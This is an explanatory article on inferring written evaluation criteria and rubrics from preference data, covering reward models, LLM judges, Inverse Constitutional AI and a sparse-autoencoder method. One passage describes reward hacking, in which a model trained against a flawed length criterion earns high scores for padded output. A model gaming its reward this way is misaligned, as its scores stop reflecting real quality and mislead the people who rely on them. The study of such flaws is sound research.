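# Extracting General Evaluation Criteria from Preference Data

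## Preference pairs, criteria and rubrics

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce a great deal of text that no program can mark as right or wrong the way it can check a sum or a piece of code. For example, no program can settle which of two condolence letters is kinder, or which explanation of a tax rule will help the reader more. Developers therefore rely on comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, usually without saying why. They then use large collections of these choices to train and rank models.

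The choices in preference data contain implicit information about what makes an answer good, so researchers have begun to infer written criteria from them. A person can inspect a criterion such as "the response corrects the user's mistaken assumption", and a model can apply it to new answers. It is often unclear whether these criteria capture what people value or only quirks of how the dataset was built.

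A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label for which response was preferred. A criterion is one written statement of what makes a response better or worse. A rubric is a set of criteria for judging responses to one prompt or many.

### How preference pairs come about

Companies rarely publish their methods for collecting human preferences. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent public datasets of human preferences. For the newest, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from records of real chatbot use and collected responses from 17 models, always pairing responses from two different models. Three to five annotators rated each pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, and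 each wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. The team dropped every pair that an annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, it kept the three ratings closest to one another, discarded the pair if those were more than two points apart, and used their rounded average as the label. Just over 40,000 pairs remained.

Much of this detail disappears before training, because developers commonly reduce the graded scale to "chosen" and "rejected". As Lambert points out, "chosen" means only that the response was better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

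AI models can do the labelling more cheaply. The best-known example is UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, a 2025 paper, four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scores every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred response, and a random one of the other three becomes the rejected response.

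Some preference pairs are labeled without a judge. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe that takes one answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and another from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, and labels the larger model's answer as preferred. Developers also build pairs by prompting a model twice, once with an instruction such as "start each sentence with the letter g" and once without it. A criterion extracted from such pairs may be useful, but it describes how large models' answers differ from small models' answers, or how answers that follow an instruction differ from those that don't, rather than a preference anyone expressed.

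### Reward models

A reward model is a model that developers train on preference pairs to predict which response people will prefer. It assigns each response a single number, the reward r. The usual link between rewards and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Under this formula, the chance that an annotator picks A depends only on the difference between A's reward and B's. Equal rewards give an even chance. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that training constrains only the differences between rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would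 change no prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every choice reflects a single scale of quality. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways real choices violate this assumption. Preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators also differ, and researchers cannot identify the types of annotator from pairwise choices alone; they need rankings of three or more responses. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert adds that the single number for quality mixes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the annotator's culture and the layout of the screen, and nobody can separate these influences by looking at the number.

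### What a judge does with a rubric

An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to compare or score responses. In the common arrangements Wolfe describes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, the judge either picks the better of two responses or scores a single response, sometimes with a reference answer. Known biases of LLM judges include favouring longer responses, their own responses and whichever response appears in a particular position. Without a rubric, a judge's standards are implicit in the model's weights.

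For each criterion in a rubric, the judge returns a yes or no, a score, or the response that does better on that criterion. A program then adds up the results, often with weights, or the judge considers all the criteria together and gives one overall verdict. The judge's preference accuracy is the share of pairs on which the final verdict agrees with the label. The same measure applies to reward models.

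How a judge applies criteria can matter as much as the criteria themselves. *CriterAlign* (2026) reports how accurately different judges predicted which of two coding responses people prefer. A judge that scored each response separately on every criterion and then compared the totals reached 47.5%, while one that compared the two responses directly on each criterion reached 61.8%. The two rubrics came from different methods, so the procedure does not explain the whole gap. A single judge without separate criteria reached 60.4%, much better than the first judge and only slightly worse than the second.

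*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) concludes that one judge with two different rubrics amounts to two different evaluators. Its example is a rubric that requires answers to be "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge using this sensible-sounding rubric may still give a high score to a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30.

Reward models and judges without a rubric also produce verdicts, but a written rubric is something people can read, edit and reuse. By reading it, they may notice that it rewards something they don't want to reward. Wolfe illustrates the value of editing with safety rules, which change often. After each change, a team with a written list can rewrite a line, whereas a team with a reward model has to adjust or re-collect its preference data. People can also give the same text to another judge, as developers have done with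 written principles since Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method of training a model on feedback from a model that follows such principles.

These advantages depend on how the rubric is written. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), requires criteria to be written in natural language, with clear relations between them. Each criterion must also be independent of the others and checkable on its own. Some rubrics grade several broad dimensions, such as clarity, while others use only yes-or-no questions, which leave the judge less room for interpretation.

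### One prompt or many

HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, uses rubrics that physicians wrote for individual conversations. Their criteria can be as specific as each case demands, but they can't be reused for other patients. Other rubrics, such as the specifications AI companies publish to describe how their models should behave, apply across many prompts. Reusing a rubric saves the work of writing new ones, but Roy and colleagues warn that a flaw in it can spread through a whole benchmark, data filter or training run.

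Broad rubrics apply to more prompts but are worse at separating good responses from bad ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written rubrics of different breadth and found that those written for a single query were best at picking out the good response. With coarser rubrics, judges often marked a criterion as satisfied by both responses, producing many ties. The test probably favoured the narrow rubrics, since the bad responses were generated with randomly chosen rubrics and were likely to miss the points specific to the query. Still, the trade-off is real. A rubric written for one prompt doesn't carry over to others, so the model or procedure that writes the rubrics must generalise instead.

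### Coverage, accuracy and ten invented pairs

A criterion's coverage is the share of pairs in a set on which it favours one response. Criterion accuracy is the share of covered pairs on which it favours the preferred response. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) define both this way in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, but call criterion accuracy "precision".

How often a criterion applies can differ widely from how often it matches the label when it does apply. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tested a criterion favouring numbered lists on AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons. It applied to only 12% of the pairs but matched the label on 73% of those. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, a criterion favouring overly lengthy responses applied to 97% of the pairs and matched the label on 57% of those,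 not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Take ten invented pairs in which people ask a chatbot factual questions, and two candidate criteria, "more accurate" and "longer".

| Pairs | The preferred response is | "More accurate" | "Longer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | more accurate and longer | match | match |
| 5 | more accurate but shorter | match | mismatch |
| 6 | less accurate but longer | mismatch | match |
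| 7–9 | equally accurate and longer | no verdict | match |
| 10 | equally accurate and shorter | no verdict | mismatch |

The criterion "more accurate" separates six of the ten pairs and matches the label on five of those six, so its coverage is 0.6 and its accuracy is 0.83. "Longer" separates all ten and matches the label on eight, so its coverage is 1.0 and its accuracy is 0.8. A method that ranks criteria by matches minus mismatches would rank "longer" first, with a score of 6 compared to 4 for "more accurate".

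These labels don't determine which rule the annotator followed. She may have checked the facts and chosen the longer response only when she found no difference, which reproduces eight of the ten labels and misses pairs 6 and 10. She may instead have always chosen the longer response without checking any facts, which also reproduces eight labels but misses pairs 5 and 10. Pairs 1 to 4 fit both rules because the longer response is also the more accurate one. Accuracy and length conflict only in pairs 5 and 6, and she chose the more accurate response in pair 5 and the longer one in pair 6. More data would help only if it included more pairs in which the longer response is less accurate.

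The difference matters once the task changes. Suppose the chatbot now writes alerts for a phone's lock screen, where people want few words, and the shorter response wins eight of ten new pairs. "Longer" still covers every pair, but its accuracy drops to 0.2. The accuracy of "more accurate" may well stay the same, since brevity doesn't make a false alert any better. A developer who kept "longer" in the rubric and trained a model against it would get padded alerts with high scores. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises without the improvement it is meant to measure.

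Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, produced the same effect in reward models. They took responses from UltraFeedback and labelled them with a rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. They then varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training pairs. With no correlation, the reward model was 69.3% accurate on new pairs of the same kind and 64.5% accurate on pairs where the two qualities favoured different responses. With a correlation of 0.9, accuracy fell only to 67.6% on the first set but to 57.8% on the second, so a test using only familiar pairs would barely have shown the problem. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

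### Four senses of generalising

Researchers who say a criterion generalises may mean any of four things. The least demanding is that it stays accurate on held-out pairs, which come from the same dataset but were not used to extract it. The criterion "longer" would probably pass that test, because the same habits shaped both the held-out pairs and the rest.

A stronger claim is that the criterion works on other tasks. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness. The best length is shorter for a summary than for creative writing, so a criterion that favours brevity cannot be equally right for both.

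The criterion may also have to work with other judges. Two models can apply words like "clear" or "appropriate" quite differently, so a rubric's good result with one judge depends partly on how that judge applies it.

Finally, a criterion may have to fit annotators other than those whose choices it was drawn from. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics and like detailed answers full of jargon. A criterion drawn from the experts' choices could fail with lay users. Because the experts also ask different questions from lay users, their data would not show whether the preference for such answers came from the people or the questions.

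### Where accidents enter

Formatting differences between responses can make a superficial criterion look accurate. Wang and colleagues report that RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, contained maths problems in which the preferred solution put its final answer in a typeset box and the rejected one put it under an "Answer" heading. A criterion such as "puts the answer in a box" would score almost perfectly on those pairs, even if every label was correct.

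Labels can also contain annotator artefacts, which are patterns that come from annotators' habits, instructions or working conditions rather than from the quality the labels should record. Wang and colleagues told annotators to check whether code had enough comments, so a criterion about comments extracted from those pairs may only restate the instruction. They also used two labelling companies. One company's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, while the other's, who handled the multilingual tasks, mostly chose ratings near "about equal". The team suspects a difference in training, though easier prompts could also explain it.

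Asking annotators for their reasons ought to help. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that reward models trained with stated reasons relied much less on features that merely accompany good behaviour. But stated reasons may not reflect how annotators chose. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), 90.1% of annotators' justifications discussed matters close to helpfulness and correctness, and only 5.9% discussed style. The paper attributes this to its instructions to concentrate on substance, but those instructions may just as easily have changed what annotators wrote more than how they chose. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives some support for this doubt, because annotators in its experiments didn't notice when researchers swapped their preferences.

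Finally, the model that puts the criteria into words can introduce bias. Findeis and colleagues note that the prompt affects what kind of criteria it produces, such as general or specific ones. The model usually knows which response won, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that criteria can therefore inherit artefacts from the direction of the labels. If the longer response won in ten pairs, a model asked to explain why may well write "more comprehensive" when "longer" would be more accurate, and a person checking the rubric would have little reason to object.

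## Inverse Constitutional AI: principles that reproduce the labels

Constitutional AI trains a chatbot from a short list of written principles, the constitution. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it at Anthropic to make a model less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. In the first stage, a model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The team then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one according to a principle. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness. The constitution had only about ten principles. People can read and argue about a list that short, but Bai and colleagues observe that nobody can grasp the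 combined effect of tens of thousands of labels.

Inverse Constitutional AI starts from the labels and works back to a constitution. In this setting a constitution is a rubric for a whole dataset, and each principle in it is a criterion. Findeis and colleagues state the problem as a maximisation:

find the constitution c that maximises agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), where c has at most n criteria

Here p_o denotes the original labels and p_M(c) the choices an LLM judge M makes on the same pairs when its prompt contains c. Agreement is the judge's preference accuracy. The limit n keeps the list short enough to read but loses detail, since five sentences can't describe everything that went into hundreds of choices. The definition includes the judge M, so a constitution that works well with one model may work badly with another.

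### From pairs to a short list

The algorithm collects many guesses about why annotators chose as they did and keeps those that fit the data. It has five steps.

1. **Generate.** An LLM receives one preference pair at a time, with its label, and proposes short rules that might explain the choice, each beginning "Select the response that". It does this under two prompts. One is neutral, and the other tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad responses, which leads it to propose unflattering rules as well.
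2. **Cluster.** An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings lie close together, and a standard algorithm (k-means) groups them.
3. **Sample.** The program keeps one rule from each cluster, at random, as a candidate criterion.
4. **Test.** An LLM looks at each pair without its label and votes on every candidate: first response, second response or not relevant. The program compares these votes with the labels.
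5. **Filter.** The program drops candidates that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n, usually five. An optional second round of clustering removes near-duplicates.

To test the constitution, Findeis and colleagues give all of it to a judge with a pair of responses, and tell the judge to follow the rules where they apply and otherwise choose at random. The constitution has no weights and no rule for resolving conflicts between criteria. The toolkit Feedback Forensics builds on this method, and Xie and colleagues later used the method as a baseline for their own, Auto-Rubric.

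The ranking in step 5 combines coverage and criterion accuracy in a particular way. For a criterion tested on N pairs,

correct − incorrect = N × coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1)

This ranking put "longer" (8 − 2 = 6) ahead of "more accurate" (5 − 1 = 4) in the ten invented pairs. A criterion that covers every pair and is right on 60% of them scores the same as one that covers 20% of the pairs and is never wrong.

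The 10% floor can also remove useful narrow criteria. It is meant to exclude rules that fit only a handful of pairs, but it also excludes a rule that is always right on the 8% of pairs it applies to. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) points out that safety rarely matters in ordinary chatbot conversations, so criteria drawn from them will understate it. A coverage floor increases this understatement by removing safety criteria that apply to too few pairs.

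Because the ranking scores each criterion separately, it can also fill a constitution with versions of the same idea. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, lists ten criteria that the ranking chose from a refined set of candidates. Five of the ten ask for specific details or concrete examples. The team also tried adding criteria one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs. This gave more varied lists, but the two methods did about equally well on held-out pairs.

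### Recovering planted rules

Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew the rules behind the labels. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write three sets of 30 pairs, with ten pairs for each of three rules. One set followed arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry. In another, the preferred answers were truthful, helpful and polite, and the last set used the same answers with the labels flipped. They compared a judge given the extracted constitution with a default judge, which was the same model prompted to pick the better response. All the models in the study date from 2023 and 2024.

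With the constitution, the judge matched 87% of the labels for the arbitrary tastes, compared with 38% for the default judge. On the flipped set it matched 84%, while the default judge matched none. On the truthful, helpful and polite answers, the default judge matched every label, and the constitution lowered the figure to 92%. These figures are averages over six runs. The team tested each constitution on the pairs it came from, so the results measure how well the method describes the data rather than how well it generalises.

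Even in such simple data, the printed constitutions can mix the intended rules with incidental features of the responses. The best one for the arbitrary tastes includes a rule to choose the response featuring a cat instead of a dog, which is close to what the team had planted. It also favors responses that stress "the calming and versatile nature of blue". The team did not plant calmness or versatility, which presumably appear because GPT-3.5-Turbo tends to mention them when recommending a blue T-shirt.

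This constitution favours blue, whereas the paper gives the planted rule as green over blue. The constitution reproduced 97% of the labels, which would have been impossible if a third of them had favoured green. The labels therefore almost certainly favoured blue, contrary to the paper's description.

The number of criteria also mattered. On the arbitrary tastes, a constitution with one criterion matched 52% of the labels, one with three matched 75%, and one with five matched 87%. Ten criteria raised this only to 90%. Three would have been enough if each had captured a different planted rule, but the method often produced two for the same rule.

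### Why flipped labels are the sharper test

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on human choices from AlpacaEval, which has 648 pairs, each labeled by four annotators. In each run they drew 65 pairs to extract a constitution and 65 others to test it, using the majority's choice as the label. They repeated the experiment with every label reversed. GPT-4o wrote the constitutions, and both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo were judges. A larger version of the reversed-label experiment used 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing.

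| Labels | Test pairs | Judge | Default | With constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| Original | 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65% | 67% |
| Flipped | 65 | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| Flipped | 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 39% |
| Flipped | 324 | GPT-4o | 34% | 61% |
| Flipped | 324 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46% | 54% |

Agreement with the original labels is weak evidence about the constitutions. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with these annotators on 73% of the pairs without a constitution, as its developers had already trained it on human preferences. It can therefore score well while ignoring the constitution, and the 68% in the first row may reflect the constitution, the judge's training, or both. On flipped labels, the judge agrees on only 27% of the pairs without a constitution, so the constitution must account for the rise to 66%.

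Henneking and Beger (2025) independently reran the method in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*. They gave a judge a constitution unrelated to the data, with rules such as preferring cats to dogs. On 500 pairs in which people had chosen the less harmful response, this judge still matched 57% of the labels. The constitution extracted from such pairs matched 61%, so its content added only about four percentage points.

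The flipped test also has a weakness, because a constitution could do well on it just by leading the judge to choose the worse response. Reversing GPT-4o's default verdicts matches 72% of the flipped labels, which is better than the constitution managed. The best constitution for flipped labels did include a criterion for "incorrect or nonsensical logic". Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few such criteria can push a judge into an "opposite persona" that reverses its preferences even on pairs the criteria don't cover.

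This shortcut works less well on the arbitrary tastes, where reversing the default judge gives only 62%, compared with 87% for the constitution. But that experiment had no held-out pairs. Together, the two tests show that written criteria can override a judge's taste and convey specific content, but neither test shows both on new human data.

The method compares more favourably with reward models. Findeis and colleagues fine-tuned a small reward model on the same flipped pairs, and it matched no more than half of the test labels, even with the larger training set. With so little data, giving a few sentences to a capable judge worked better than fine-tuning. They think a reward model trained on far more data might outperform their method, though nobody could read its reasons.

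### The work done by testing and filtering

The team removed each step in turn to see which ones mattered, repeating the synthetic and flipped AlpacaEval experiments each time. Without testing and filtering, constitutions consisted of randomly chosen candidates, and every result fell sharply. Preference accuracy dropped from 87% to 52% on the arbitrary tastes, from 84% to 31% on the flipped synthetic labels and from 66% to 41% on flipped AlpacaEval. Model-generated explanations of why someone chose a response are evidently unreliable until they are checked against other choices.

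Removing duplicates made much less difference. Without that step, accuracy fell from 87% to 80% on the arbitrary tastes but rose from 66% to 70% on flipped AlpacaEval, perhaps because repetition helped overcome the judge's own preferences. When the model saw five pairs at a time while proposing rules, accuracy rose to 72% on flipped AlpacaEval but fell from 84% to 69% on the flipped synthetic labels.

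However, later filtering can't improve poor candidate rules. When Henneking and Beger ran the algorithm, it produced narrow rules, such as one favouring responses that engage with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They asked for more general rules and replaced the random pick in step 3 with the rule nearest the centre of each cluster. These changes raised accuracy from 71% to 74% on pairs from UltraFeedback whose two responses had clearly different ratings. On the human harmlessness labels, accuracy stayed at about 61%.

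Clifford and colleagues also used a model to rewrite middling criteria, showing it pairs on which each criterion had succeeded and failed. This raised a judge's accuracy on held-out pairs only from 64.5% to 65.5%, averaged over three datasets and six models. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin (2026) instead collects competing explanations through a debate between personas, and reports predicting preferences in creative writing better than earlier principle-based methods.

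### Other judges and other people

If a constitution captures something general, it should work with a judge other than the model that wrote it. Findeis and colleagues took the constitution for flipped labels that had done best on the training pairs and gave it to two models from another company. Claude 3 Opus matched 59% of the test labels with it and 24% without it, and Claude 3 Haiku matched 60% with it and 37% without it. GPT-4o, which had written the constitution, reached 70%. Much of the effect carried over, although they tested only one constitution this way, and its message, "choose the worse response", is easy for any capable model to follow.

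Individual criteria transfer less well between models. Clifford and colleagues had six models vote on the same 60 criteria. When two models both marked a criterion as relevant to a pair, they chose the same response 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this disagreement is noise, since repeated votes by the same model matched only 81% of the time. The rest comes from differences in how models interpret the same criterion.

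It is harder to judge from the experiments so far whether one person's constitution also works for another. Findeis and colleagues extracted three criteria for each of two Chatbot Arena users with different tastes, using 12 labelled pairs from one and nine from the other. A judge matched 93% of the first user's labels when given that user's own constitution and 83% when given the other user's. For the second user, the figures were 94% and 80%. With so few pairs, a gap of ten points is about one label, and the team again tested on the pairs it had used for extraction. Some criteria only make sense for the conversation they came from, such as one that rewards context about the word "plagiarism".

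The team also compared two groups in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,396 people from many countries and 21 models, often about values and controversial topics. The dataset's creators had noticed that people born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, while people born in another ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs in which the first group had preferred Mistral-7b and 80 in which the second had rejected Llama-2-7b, and extracted a constitution from each set.

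| Labels from | Default judge | First group's constitution | Second group's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 58% | 77% | 50% |
| Second group | 57% | 38% | 61% |

Neither group's constitution worked for the other group. The first group's criteria repeatedly favored concise answers, while the second group's often favored more detail. Findeis and colleagues suggest that conciseness explains why the first group liked Mistral-7b.

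Because of how the pairs were chosen, every preferred response in the first set came from Mistral-7b, so the criteria may instead describe how that model writes when it wins, regardless of who is judging. Extracting a constitution from pairs in which people from other regions preferred Mistral-7b would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

In a further experiment, the team extracted constitutions from 100 pairs in which people had chosen the more helpful response and from 100 in which they had chosen the less harmful one, then tested each on 1,000 new pairs of both kinds. Each beat the default judge on its own kind of data and did poorly on the other. The harmlessness constitutions contained principles against promoting illegal acts, while the helpfulness ones often concerned tone and engagement. These results are better evidence that a constitution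 can work on new pairs, but they don't separate changes in values from changes in task, because the harmlessness prompts came from people trying to provoke bad behaviour.

### Verbosity and numbered lists

Findeis and colleagues also used the method to search for biases in preference data. They generated 400 candidate criteria from 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena, and hand-picked those that looked like undesirable reasons to prefer a response. GPT-4o-mini then applied these criteria to about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. The table gives coverage first and criterion accuracy second. An accuracy below 50% means that annotators tended to choose the response the criterion did not favor.

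| "Select the response that..." | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 80%, 52% | 97%, 57% | 97%, 58% |
| provides a numbered list format | 12%, 73% | 46%, 62% | 18%, 72% |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 11%, 59% | 11%, 57% | 31%, 49% |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 2%, 50% | 10%, 41% | 46%, 58% |
| is overly general and vague | 16%, 30% | 10%, 27% | 23%, 26% |

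Responses with numbered lists won clearly in all three datasets, while length had a weaker effect on far more pairs. The method ranks the length criterion above the list criterion in Chatbot Arena, with a net gain of about 14 labels per 100 pairs compared with 11, and below it in AlpacaEval.

The word "overly" in the first criterion is questionable, because it's unlikely that 97% of the pairs contained a response that was too long. The voting prompt didn't allow ties, and the model probably just picked the longer response each time. If so, longer responses won 57% or 58% of the comparisons, either because annotators liked padding or because the longer responses contained more useful information. The model that wrote the criterion may have added "overly" because its prompt asked for bad qualities.

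The datasets also differ in ways that a single list of criteria would hide. Responses that put neutrality ahead of information tended to win in PRISM and lose in Chatbot Arena. PRISM's annotators may value neutrality more, or people in general may value it more on the controversial subjects that PRISM covers.

The search found no clear signs of social or cultural bias, but Findeis and colleagues warn that it could have missed such biases, because they may affect only a few pairs and the method favours criteria that apply widely.

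### Several constitutions for the same labels

Findeis and colleagues raise the most serious objections to their own method. A constitution that reproduces the labels may have nothing to do with how annotators chose, since the experiments show only a correlation. Several quite different constitutions may also fit the labels equally well. They compare this to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, where very different models explain the same data equally well. In the ten invented pairs, for example, two different habits each reproduce eight of the labels.

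The team replies that a constitution can be useful even if nobody followed it. In three of the six runs on the original AlpacaEval labels, the constitution contained a criterion favouring verbose or redundant responses. The annotators probably didn't mean to reward redundancy, but a reward model trained on their choices might learn to do so, and the bias would then be hard to find among its parameters. In a constitution, a person can see the criterion and delete it. The team also suggests removing some of the pairs that support an unwanted criterion, or adding pairs that go against it.

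This is a good argument for using constitutions to inspect data, but editing them may help less than hoped. The first criterion in the best AlpacaEval constitution favours redundant information, and the second favours detailed information and context. A careful reader would probably delete only the first, and the judge might still favour longer responses. Findeis and colleagues left tests of these remedies to future work.

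Clifford and colleagues later gave an example of two constitutions that fit the same data, produced by running the method on PRISM with DeepSeek v3.1 and with GPT-4o-mini. The constitutions matched 65.7% and 66.0% of the held-out labels, and the team chose these two runs because their scores were so close. DeepSeek's criteria included expressing understanding of the user's concern and fully embodying a character's traits. GPT-4o-mini's included giving practical advice on cash flow and inviting the user to say more.

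Much of the accuracy in this example may have come from the judges rather than the constitutions. When the researchers replaced the judge with a majority vote over the criteria, DeepSeek's constitution matched 65.2% of the labels and GPT-4o-mini's only 60.8%. Across all their experiments with the original method, a judge and a majority vote using the same criteria gave the same answer on just 73% of pairs. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a constitution should be evaluated together with whatever applies it, since a judge can apply standards that aren't in the text where the text is vague or incomplete.

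Newer models have improved the results only slightly. In the same study, GPT-5.4-mini's agreement with held-out labels was 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, depending on the dataset. Better models may write and apply criteria more skilfully, but their criteria are still guesses at reasons that the labels don't contain.

Bell and colleagues use a pair from HelpSteer2 to show how such a guess can go wrong. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one response, the assistant says it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, longer response, which the annotator preferred, it asks what the two words mean. A model given only the label might well propose "more detailed" as the reason. But the annotator's written explanation was about tone, because the first response seemed snarky and dismissive.

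Their alternative draws criteria from annotators' written reasons and from people's general statements about how AI should behave. In a survey of 51 people, 41 preferred the resulting constitution to one the original method extracted from the same preference pairs. Half of the new criteria came from the general statements, so this result doesn't show that written reasons led to a more faithful account of the labels. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and those subjects were much more common in the general statements than in annotators' reasons. When 50 other people rated the criteria one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set.

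## What's In My Human Feedback: criteria found with a sparse autoencoder

Inverse Constitutional AI starts by asking a language model why one response won, so its criteria begin as the model's guesses. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) first finds regular differences between paired responses and has a language model describe each one. It uses the preference labels only after that, to check which differences are associated with winning. The model that writes the descriptions isn't shown which response won, so that knowledge can't lead it to present the winner's quirks as merits.

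### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues split the making of a preference dataset into three factors:

Pr(prompt, responses, label) = Pr(prompt) × Pr(responses | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, responses)

Someone writes a prompt, models generate two responses, and an annotator picks one. The responses determine the dataset's measurable preferences, which are the features that differ between the two responses. The annotator's choices determine its expressed preferences, which are the features that predict those choices.

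Annotators can't express a preference if the responses don't differ in the relevant way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the models produce only secular replies, people's choices won't reflect this difference.

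Such gaps are common. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses at a time from a range of models, only 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values. When they asked a single model to write four responses at once representing "diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They used the second approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries.

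In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sent each opening prompt to up to four of 21 models, and told the models to answer in at most 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

For both PRISM and Community Alignment, people were invited to talk to a chatbot about something that reflected their values, but Movva and colleagues found that the responses varied in different ways. In PRISM, they differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For example, one model gives information about abortion and another declines to discuss it. In Community Alignment, the style is fairly constant and the content varies. Some responses recommend luxury and others a tight budget, or some offer practical steps and others advice about mindset. Researchers can therefore use PRISM to learn whether people want a chatbot to voice opinions on religion, but they can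 learn little from it about people's taste in travel tips. The team thinks the difference probably comes from how responses were sampled for each dataset.

This part of the analysis needs no labels, so a developer can run it before paying annotators and write new responses if the existing ones don't vary in the intended ways.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

First, an OpenAI embedding model represents each response in a pair as a list of 1,536 numbers, and the program subtracts response B's list from response A's. The result, d, reflects how the two texts differ in meaning, but nobody can read it because no single number corresponds to a concept such as "refuses the request". *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) explains this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that neural networks can represent more features than they have dimensions because only a few features are present at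 a time. Each number then helps represent many features.

An autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to convert its input into a code and to rebuild the input from that code. A sparse autoencoder has to do this with a code that consists mostly of zeros:

z = sparsify(W_enc · d + b)

d̂ = W_dec · z

Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make the reconstruction d̂ as close as possible to d. Each entry of z is a feature, and each column of W_dec is the pattern of 1,536 numbers that one feature contributes to d̂. Since the network can use only a few patterns for any one pair, it tends to learn patterns that recur across many pairs. These patterns often correspond to something a person can name.

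Movva and colleagues train a separate autoencoder on each dataset. Each autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active (non-zero) in an average pair. A feature's sign shows which response has more of it. If response A uses a bulleted list and response B asks a clarifying question, the list feature should ideally be positive, the clarifying-question feature negative, and nearly all the others zero. Most sparse autoencoders don't allow negative values. When the team tried this restriction, the network learned many differences twice, once for each response.

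Thirty-two features is very few compared with the autoencoders used to study the inner workings of language models, such as the one with 16,384 features in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026). Movva and colleagues argue that two chatbot answers differ in only a few ways. Raising the number of features to 128 did not improve label prediction and made a larger share of the features redundant or hard to describe. However, on Community Alignment it raised the number of distinct, describable features from 24 to 72, so a list of 32 leaves out many finer differences.

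### From features to criteria

In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what sets response A apart. It does this five times with different pairs. GPT-5-mini then checks each description by reading 300 other pairs in which the feature is active and marking which response fits the description better. The team calculates the correlation between these judgments and the feature's activations, keeps the description with the highest correlation, and drops the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant.

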